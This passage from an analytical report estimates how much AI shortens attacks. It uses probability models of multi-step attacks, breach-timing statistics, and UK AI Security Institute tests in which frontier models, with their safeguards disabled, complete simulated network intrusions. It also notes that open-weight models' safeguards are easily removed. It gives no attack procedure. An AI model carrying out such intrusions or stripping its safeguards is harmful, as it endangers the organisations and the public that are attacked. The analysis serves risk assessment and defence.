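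National security experts also tend to worry about less-skilled actors. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of these experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. About 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states, though a survey of opinion cannot show that they are right.

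The rarity of people who want to cause mass harm is more reassuring about individuals than about states. A government can assign scientists to a weapons programme without telling them its purpose, as the Soviet Union did with thousands of researchers who believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The risk from such a programme therefore depends very little on how many biologists have that motive. But the programme would already have money, laboratories and experienced staff, so AI would have to speed up its work considerably to change what it could finish within two years.

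## How steps, retries and delays combine

Both sides of the debate appeal to the number of steps in an attack, but the odds of a successful attack also depend on whether an attacker can try again, how many attackers there are, and how long the work takes. The attackers in the worked examples are invented, as are all their probabilities, durations and headcounts.

### Steps, retries and attackers

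As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attacker who passes each of n independent steps with probability p has this chance P of completing them all:

P = p^n

If each of an attack's ten steps has a 0.8 chance of success, the whole attack has a chance of about 0.11. Raising each step to 0.95 raises the total to about 0.60, so a modest improvement at every step makes success more than five times as likely. The same improvement at only three of the ten steps raises the total to just 0.18. AI therefore has a small effect on a long chain if it helps only with information and planning, as in the friction argument, but a large effect if it helps a little at every step.

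Retries can matter even more. An attacker who gets k independent tries at a step passes it with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, allowing three tries per step raises that chance to 0.992, and a chain of ten such steps has about a 0.92 chance of success. Retries remove almost all the protection that came from the length of the chain. This holds only if the attacker can repeat a failed step without losing the earlier ones. If any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, three attempts at the whole chain give only a 0.29 chance of success.

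The retry formula also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is often false. Someone who failed for lack of skill will probably fail again for the same reason. AI agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task by themselves, have this problem too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a research non-profit, describes how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on a group of tasks where its overall success rate was about 50%. It always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a 50% chance per try, the formula would predict 88% success within three tries. If the agent had a 50% chance only on the mixed third, three tries would give about 63%, and more tries could not raise that above two-thirds.

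The value of a retry seems to vary with the work. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, includes three runs of one model on each task. On easy tasks, the average run succeeded 39.6% of the time, and the model solved 56.3% of the tasks at least once. That second figure would have been about 78% if every task had had the same odds and the runs had been independent. On the hard tasks, of which there were only 34, the average run succeeded 13.7% of the time and the model solved 32.4% at least once, close to the 36% that the same calculation predicts. Each run also started afresh, whereas a person who works out why an attempt failed could do better on the next one than this calculation predicts.

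Retries help less when a failure uses up money or materials, takes a long time, or alerts somebody. Suppose each failure has a one-in-four chance of ending the project. With three tries per step, the ten-step attack then has a 0.53 chance of success, compared with 0.92 if failures never end the project. If each failure has an even chance of ending it, the chance of success falls to 0.30. Time also limits retries. A step that takes six months allows at most four tries in two years, even if the attacker does nothing else.

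For N attackers who each have an independent chance P of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)^N

If P is one in a thousand and a thousand people try, this is about 0.63. A very low chance per attacker is therefore reassuring only if few people try, and N counts those who actually make an attempt, not everyone who has the means. (Sandberg and Nelson's model uses a range of abilities where this formula has a single P.)

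Attackers aren't independent either, because they face the same barriers. Suppose a safeguard has an even chance of stopping all thousand of them, and that if it fails, each independently has a two-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding. The average chance per attacker is still one in a thousand, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.43. The expected number of successes remains one because successes are more likely to come several at a time when the safeguard fails.

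### Time and discovery

None of these formulas includes the time an attack takes. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, and the steps happen one after another, the total time falls to this fraction of the original:

(1 − f) + f/s

If an attack takes 100 days and AI can speed up 60 of them tenfold, those 60 days become 6, the other 40 stay the same, and the total falls to 46. Speeding up the 60 days a hundredfold would save only about five more days, and no speed-up of those 60 days could bring the total below 40. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. An attacker would gain more by extending the tenfold speed-up to another 20 days of work, which would cut the total to 28.

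We therefore learn little about an attack from a claim that AI does some task ten times faster unless we know what fraction of the total time that task takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. This is evidence about the speedup, s, but the fraction of the total time, f, could still be small.

The 40-day floor could drop even if no single wait gets shorter. Suppose it consists of a ten-day wait that the attacker goes through four times because of mistakes. Advice that prevents two of the mistakes would save 20 days. But if some steps run in parallel, speeding up one that finishes early anyway saves no time.

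Whether the saving matters over one to two years depends on how long the attack would take without AI. An attack that would take 100 days already fits into that period. One that would take five years would still take 2.3 years with the same tenfold speed-up of 60% of the work, just outside the period. If that 60% took no time at all, the attack would take two years.

Speed matters in another way if somebody might discover the attacker. With a constant daily risk of discovery h, the chance of staying undiscovered for T days is:

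exp(−hT)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the chance shrinks by the same proportion every day. For the imaginary attack above, the chances of finishing undiscovered are:

| Daily risk of discovery | Over 100 days | Over 46 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 10% |

Working faster can make an attacker many times more likely to succeed when defenders are watchful, although the odds remain poor. It hardly changes the odds when discovery is unlikely.

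But working faster may also raise the daily risk of discovery. An automated intruder can make more attempts in an hour, and each may set off an alarm. Suppliers may be more suspicious of someone who makes a year's purchases in a month. Using a commercial model adds another risk, because the company may be monitoring for misuse. Cutting the time from 100 days to 46 makes discovery less likely only if the daily risk grows by a factor of less than about 2.2. If it triples from 1% to 3%, the chance of staying undiscovered falls from 37% to 25%.

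Treating the risk of detection as constant is a simplification. Much of the real risk may come at a few moments, such as a purchase or the first contact with a target. If so, shortening the planning before those moments would barely help the attacker stay hidden.

### A half-life for AI agents

The discovery formula also gives a rough description of how AI agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used it to explain measurements that METR had made of agents' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI system completes with a stated reliability. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that success fell with length roughly as if an agent ran a constant risk of failing in each minute of human working time. If H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its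 chance of completing a task of length t is:

0.5^(t/H)

H works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of length H has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. Under the model, the chance of success is 80% for tasks about a third as long as H and 99% for tasks about a seventieth as long.

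Ord's explanation again treats a task as a series of independent steps whose chances of success multiply. A longer task contains more subtasks, failure at any of them ruins the whole, and agents aren't good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The humans in METR's data succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their errors. Ord also pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern.

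Even the original data fit the half-life model only roughly. The model predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but the METR paper that Ord built on, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found them four to six times shorter. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) later compared several curves across 36 combinations of AI model and task. A constant proportional decline, as in the half-life model, fitted best in 28. In the others, strong AI models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed.

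By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the risk of failure to change during a task. The reanalysis replaces the exponent t/H with (t/H)^k, where k is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A falling risk makes a large difference for tasks well beyond an agent's horizon, as a long attack would often be. For a task ten times as long as H, the success rate is 0.1% if the risk is constant and about 6% if k is 0.6.

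Nobody knows which curve to trust at such lengths. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than his revised version, and that the two give estimates twentyfold apart for the length of task agents can complete with 99% reliability. Even METR's 80% horizons are disputed. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, estimates that they are off by a factor of about ten.

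METR's data also don't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Each task has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow the risk of failure through any single one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a declining curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within every task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents' successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, so the average risk appears to fall. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

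The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

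Zhao also tested whether the odds of getting a step right are fixed. A small open model worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a chain of 48, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Most of the difference came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger effect. The tasks were artificial and the models small, but the result is a reason to doubt any calculation that raises p, measured on isolated steps, to the power n, because the real chance of finishing could be lower.

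However, when Zhao gave the model the correct halfway answer and asked for the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to the level for short chains. This suggests that checking intermediate results could help a lot. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that under Ord's original model the number of attempts needed per success grows exponentially with the length of the task. A task ten half-lives long would take about 1,000 complete attempts per success. If somebody could divide it into ten equal pieces, check each one and repeat only the failures, a success would take about 20 attempts at single pieces.

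An attacker can retry a failed step only after learning that it has failed. An intruder in a computer network often finds out at once, while a beginner in a laboratory may not find out for weeks. The same number of steps could therefore be a much weaker barrier in a network than in a laboratory.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people should avoid this kind of multiplication altogether. He uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for listing the stages an outcome requires, assigning each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number. His main example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last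 two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

According to Yudkowsky, estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive steps usually go wrong because people don't update enough on the earlier steps. The probability of each step should assume that all earlier steps succeeded, and those successes are evidence about the attacker's ability. Suppose half of all attackers pass each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The average chance of passing the first step is 80%, and using 80% for all ten steps gives an 11% chance of completing them. But an attacker who has passed nine steps is almost certainly from the stronger half and has about a 94% chance of passing the tenth. The correct chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all ten is 31%.

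People also forget alternative routes. If each of the ten steps can be done in two independent ways, each with a 0.8 chance of working, the chance of finishing rises from 0.11 to 0.66. People also dislike giving extreme probabilities, so a longer list of steps produces a lower estimate, which gives a sceptic a motive to keep splitting steps. If somebody splits each of the ten steps in two but leaves the chance for each at 0.8, instead of raising it to 0.89, the total falls from 0.11 to 0.01.

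Yudkowsky's most scathing example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and had left out alternative routes because he thought only one was at all likely. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust fully, but he thought listing the stages was still better than guessing the overall probability. Businesses routinely break estimates into stages when they predict how many people who see an advertisement will visit a site and eventually buy something.

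Kaufman is right that some conjunctions are improbable. A lottery ticket that must match six numbers has a tiny chance of winning, and multiplying is a correct way to calculate it. Multiplication is valid whenever each probability is conditional on the earlier stages and the total includes every route. The evidence for the individual probabilities is usually the weak point. A business can estimate them by counting thousands of customers at each stage, but there are far too few attempts at mass harm to estimate them that way for attackers.

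Making the estimates conditional doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied conditional estimates of between 16% and 95% for a series of steps towards AI that could do nearly all valuable work cheaply, and got 0.4%. The method is valid, but if they were a little too pessimistic at every step for the same reason, the errors multiplied too.

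Yudkowsky's objections all apply to the argument that an attack is unlikely because it has thirty steps. They apply less to the stronger version of the friction argument, which depends on a few difficult stages rather than a long list of steps. Supporters of that version still have to show that those stages are hard for people who have completed the earlier ones, and that there is no easier way around them.

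### What one would have to measure

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need to know how far success at one step predicts success at the next. They can measure this from repeated attempts by the same person or system, but not from average success rates. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases where an AI system tried one of METR's tasks repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Zhao recommends that evaluators also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points. The same records for human participants would show whether those who pass a difficult early step also pass most of the others.

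Each retry takes time and money, and a failure may lead to the attacker's discovery. Trials can measure the time and, to some extent, the money. The chance of discovery is harder to estimate because records omit failures that nobody noticed. Estimates based on known failures will therefore overstate the risk to the attacker.

To measure the share of time that AI cannot shorten, researchers would have to time each stage with and without AI, and record separately how long people spent working, waiting and repeating failed steps. A trial that reports only how many people finished by a deadline can't measure that share. A test that supplies the equipment and materials can't either, because it leaves out the time needed to obtain them, which may be a large part of what AI leaves unchanged.

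## How long ordinary network breaches take

Network breaches are better recorded than most other attacks, because computers keep logs and victims hire investigators to read them. Security firms publish timings from these investigations every year, but each of the usual measures covers only the time between two particular events, not the whole attack. A measure can change because intruders got faster, defenders got slower, or the mix of intruders changed.

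Most of the figures come from three firms' reports on 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, the part of Google that responds to breaches. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the company's Unit 42 team handled. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, draws on its tracking of more than 280 named attacker groups.

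| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, median | Intruder enters | Intrusion comes to light | 14 days | 11 days (2024) |
| Hand-off time, median | First group enters | Second group has access | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours (2022) |
| Breakout time, average | Intruder enters | Intruder first moves to another system | 29 minutes | About 48 minutes (2024) |
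| Time to data theft, median | Intruder enters | Confirmed theft | 2 days | |
| Time to data theft, fastest quarter | Intruder enters | Confirmed theft | Within 72 minutes | Within 285 minutes (2024) |
| Time to exploit, mean | Software maker releases a fix | Attackers first use the flaw | −7 days | |

(CrowdStrike describes the change in breakout time as a 65% increase in speed, which implies the 48 minutes for 2024.)

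### Time until discovery

Dwell time is how long an intruder goes undetected, which can be longer or shorter than the time the attack takes. If an intruder copies a database in an hour and is noticed six months later, the dwell time is six months. If an intruder would need six months to do any damage but defenders notice and stop the attack on the second day, the dwell time is two days.

Dwell time depends little on the attacker's work, as its long-run trend shows. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, but breaking into a network did not become fourteen times easier. Defenders probably got better at noticing breaches, and ransomware probably contributed too, because criminals who lock a victim's files have to tell the victim to get paid. In the 2025 cases behind Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attackers revealed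 14% of all breaches and 44% of those involving ransomware. When attackers reveal a breach, dwell time is a rough upper limit on how long the attack took, since they have little reason to send the demand before finishing the work.

Spies, by contrast, want to stay in a network as long as they can. The median dwell time was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Spies stay to keep reading the victim's files and fake employees stay to keep drawing a salary, so their long stays are not a sign that the work is slow or difficult.

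These cases also explain most of the rise from 11 days to 14. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups went from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. This shift raises the median even if every kind of intruder behaves as before. Stays involving one stealthy espionage tool averaged 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators may be unable to establish how or when such an intruder got in.

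Dwell time can still be used to estimate the risk of discovery. If the daily risk were constant, as in the worked examples above, a median of 14 days would imply a risk of about 5% a day, and a median of 122 days about 0.6%. An intruder who needed 100 days would almost certainly fail at 5% a day but would have better than even odds of succeeding at 0.6%. These estimates are loose because they leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovered, which makes the risk look too high, and those that defenders ended quickly without calling Mandiant, which makes it look too low. But the gap between the two figures suggests that an intruder who puts stealth first can often work inside a network for months.

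### Time until another group takes over

Many breaches involve two criminal groups. One specialises in getting into large numbers of organisations and passes the access to the other, which installs ransomware or does other serious damage. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

That drop of more than a thousandfold reflects a change in how the two groups work together, not a matching increase in the speed of the same work. The first group used to advertise its access on underground markets and wait for a buyer. Mandiant reports that it now increasingly works directly with a partner and installs the partner's preferred software during the original infection. SecurityWeek adds that in many cases the hand-off may be automated. The two groups still have to find each other, agree terms and prepare the software,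 but they do this before the measured time begins, and one agreement can cover many victims.

The measured time also ends when the second group gets access, which may be well before it does anything. Mandiant notes that these groups can use their footholds on their own schedule, so a hand-off of 22 seconds doesn't mean that damage follows within a minute.

None of this requires AI, since an ordinary script can install a second program in seconds. Specialisation and preparation explain the fall since 2023 without language models, though it coincided with their spread. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

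The hand-off figure is better evidence about the difficulty of coordinating, which criminals reduce sharply by dealing repeatedly with the same people. The share of ransomware cases that began with an earlier compromise, often by another group, rose from 15% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Someone planning a single catastrophic attack would probably find such partnerships harder to form, because they depend on repeat business and because a criminal who will help with extortion might refuse to help with mass killing, if only to avoid police attention.

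### Time until the intruder spreads or steals

Breakout time matters to defenders because an intruder who is still confined to one machine is relatively easy to remove. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike's 29-minute average covers financially motivated criminals and leaves out the spies who move slowly on purpose. The average also covers only part of the attack, since an intruder who has reached a second machine must still find something worth stealing or damaging.

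The fastest breakout that CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of entry. These cases show that such speeds are possible, but they are weak evidence of a trend, because the fastest recorded time tends to fall as a firm observes more intrusions, even if the typical intruder gets no faster.

CrowdStrike credits AI with the faster average, but its announcement doesn't compare intrusions that used AI with similar ones that didn't. Another plausible explanation is that more intruders now start by logging in as administrators, which can let them reach other machines within minutes without AI. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity systems, such as stolen passwords and accounts with too many privileges, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations.

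Comparisons between years will also get harder. Until this year, CrowdStrike's other annual report, on threat hunting, counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands. The August edition adds automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). CrowdStrike says this gives a more accurate picture, and it may well be right. But adding automated attacks to an average can make intruders look faster even if no human intruder has sped up.

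Of these measures, the time to data theft comes closest to the duration of a finished attack. Half of Palo Alto Networks' cases reached this point within two days. The better-known figure of 72 minutes applies only to the fastest quarter of cases. The company's announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes it to "the fastest cases" without saying how many there were, so a reader could easily mistake it for a record or a typical time.

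The fastest quarter of intrusions took up to 285 minutes to reach data theft in 2024 and up to 72 minutes in 2025, hence the headline that attacks are now four times faster. But the share of cases that reached data theft within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. If both figures cover the same set of cases, between 19% and 25% of the 2024 intruders had stolen data within 72 minutes, against 25% in 2025, a rise of at most six percentage points. Few cases in 2024 reached data theft between one hour and five, so a small rise in the share of fast cases was enough to lower the quartile by several hours. The fastest intruders did speed up, but the change across all cases was much smaller than "four times faster" suggests.

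Palo Alto Networks calls AI a "massive friction reducer" that shortens the time from access to impact. Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* (2026), a follow-up article that interviews two of the team's managers, concludes that AI is changing the speed and scale of attacks more than the attacks themselves. One manager said that campaigns using AI had not yet had major impacts, though he expected this to change. Individual AI-assisted intrusions are better evidence of AI's contribution than yearly totals, which can't separate it from everything else that changed.

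For a limit of one to two years, the two-day median is more informative than any of the records. An attack that took a hundred times as long would still finish within seven months of entry. If friction keeps network attacks from causing a catastrophe in that period, it probably does so by making them fail, or by keeping most people from attempting them, since delay after entry is far too short. (Attacks with physical effects need further stages that these figures do not cover.)

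### Cases that the firms never see

Investigators mostly see breaches that went badly for the victim, so their cases over-represent intruders who made progress. Palo Alto Networks says that each of its cases had escalated to the point where the client's security staff called for backup. An intrusion that a filter blocked, or that an analyst stopped in ten minutes, would rarely become such a case.

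The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed. The median time to theft among successful attacks could be two days whether one attempt in ten leads to a theft or one in ten thousand. The friction argument depends at least as much on the success rate as on the time, and these reports don't include the success rate.

Selection bias probably makes the typical attack look faster as well. Slow intruders give defenders more time to notice them, so they are more likely to be stopped before they steal any data, and those cases are left out of time-to-theft figures. Breakout time has the same problem because it excludes intruders who never get past the first machine. Dwell time instead excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered.

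Clients of these firms aren't a random sample of possible targets either. Unit 42 worked with large organisations. Small utilities and hospitals that can't afford such help are probably scarce in the data, although an attack on one could matter a great deal to the public. All three companies also sell protection against fast attacks, which may help explain why the headline used the 72 minutes rather than the two days, though it is no reason to doubt their measurements.

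The largest gap is the work before entry, such as studying a target and preparing a malicious file. Nearly all of this work happens on the attacker's own computers. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that much of attackers' use of AI also happens there, where the company cannot directly observe it.

Some of this hidden work must have been considerable. Identity-based techniques accounted for 65% of the initial entries in Unit 42's cases, and where these relied on stolen credentials, someone had to steal or buy them first. A fake employee has to apply for jobs and pass interviews. The published figures would be the same whether a theft that took two days from entry followed an afternoon of preparation or a year of it, so AI could save an attacker months without changing them. Measured time can also fall without an equal saving in total time. The hand-off time fell sharply partly because criminals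 moved work to before the measurement starts.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Attackers most often get in through software flaws, which accounted for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher gives an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days. The number is negative because attackers often use a flaw before its maker has released a fix.

A few very early attacks can bring the average down to minus seven days even if attackers usually strike after the fix is released. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, but defenders had ten days to install the fix for nine of the ten flaws. The figure also omits the time attackers spent finding each flaw and working out how to use it.

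VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, instead publishes the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell slightly, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, so the shorter median doesn't seem to come from a surge of attacks in the first few weeks.

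The number of recorded flaws has grown much faster than that. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). A flaw enters the record when somebody finds and reports it, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become twice as faulty in a year. Reporting a flaw also gives the maker a chance to fix it.

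Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of 2026's flaws. That share has stayed stable while the total number of flaws has risen sharply, so the number of exploited flaws has grown too. The 2026 count of exploited flaws had reached 1,363 by mid-November, already more than 50% above the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) counted in all of 2025.

The number of newly exploited flaws did not double along with the number published because the share exploited fell. According to Garrity, new exploited flaws amounted to 2.7% of newly published ones in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows that the figure had fallen to 1.9% by the first half of 2025 and to 1.4% a year later. Discovery grew faster than exploitation, which is good for defenders if they can install the fixes in time.

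In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose 45% over the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws rose only 10%. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest", but warned that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years after a flaw is published. VulnCheck had counted 495 exploited flaws by the end of June. If its November total was counted by the same rules, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Exploitation seems to have started keeping pace with discovery, although some of the increase may be late evidence of older attacks.

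Google also found an increase. It counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Flaws exploited before a fix existed rose only from 8 a month to 11, so more than half of the increase came from flaws that already had a fix, where installing it sooner could have helped. Google's totals are far smaller than VulnCheck's, which draw on dozens of outside sources and include many flaws in website add-ons. Google also cautions that its tracking of attacks before a fix may be incomplete.

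Criminals may use one flaw to breach thousands of networks and another to breach only one, so a 50% increase in the number of exploited flaws could mean a much larger or smaller increase in victims.

There is little evidence so far that the flaws AI finds are unusually dangerous. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. On this evidence, AI increases the number of exploited flaws mainly by increasing the number of known flaws. But the sample contains only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret.

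## How far AI shortens network attacks

Tests of individual models isolate AI's effect better than yearly breach figures do, but the tests use simulated networks. Individual intrusions involve real companies and defenders, but investigators usually have to guess how long the same attack would have taken without AI.

### Tests on simulated networks

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

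AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better, finishing the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second range, a simulated industrial system, in 3 of 10. No model had finished the second range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true rate between about 7% and 65% could plausibly finish 3 times in 10, and one with a rate between about 26% and 88% could plausibly finish 6 times. The later version is probably better, since it also finished a range that the earlier one couldn't, but the results don't show that it's twice as good.

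If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the chance of passing each step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%. The steps are unlikely to be equally hard, though. The first version's seven failed attempts got through about 18 steps on average, and they may have stalled at a few difficult steps.

The number of steps in an attack poorly predicts its difficulty. Models finished the seven-step industrial range later and less often than the 32-step range. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the industrial network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

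On both ranges, AISI started the models inside the network and nobody defended it, so the results are evidence about the models' skill inside a weakly protected network, not about discovery.

AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The range simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the company's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so every time they finished a run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026). The fastest run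 took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

On a cautious reading, twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74%. The result weakens the objection that AISI's ranges are puzzles with a built-in solution, because the models found routes the designers had not intentionally included. But success against stronger controls is only indirect evidence of how the models would do on a network with alert staff. Security controls mostly make an intruder's moves harder, while staff who investigate an alarm can end the whole attempt.

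AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so a customer using the public versions shouldn't expect the same performance. Cost would barely limit how often an attacker with an unsafeguarded model could retry. Slower runs presumably cost more than $50, but a failed attempt would still be cheap compared with paying a skilled team for days.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a separate set of shorter problems that each test a narrow skill. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

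In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The difference matters a great deal over the next two years. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows eightfold in that time, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. (It also warned against treating the fitted curve as a forecast.)

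The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left models out one at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The 4.7-month figure is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task, which makes the horizons shorter than they would otherwise be. The cap keeps old and new models comparable. Without it, recent models succeed so often on these tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that the models would do better with even more.

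Even with the cap, AISI is running out of hard enough tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Any time horizon estimated for a model that good extrapolates beyond the longest task, and the data can't show how much less reliable the model would be on an attack that takes experts a week.

The companies that own the strongest models can restrict who uses them, but those restrictions may not delay misuse for long. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can easily remove these models' safeguards. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But even if the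 gap returned to ten months, models as capable as those AISI tested in December would be freely available before the end of 2027.

### Intrusions that investigators have timed

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that the team investigated in September 2026. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on an extortion case from the Israeli security company Sygnia. On 1 December, Microsoft published details of an intrusion at an internet provider, which The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic's September threat report, which covered the five biology cases, also included several network cases.

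| Investigator | Measured time | Estimate without AI | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Under 10 hours | About two weeks, by Unit 42 | A person set the goals and made the main decisions; AI agents carried them out |
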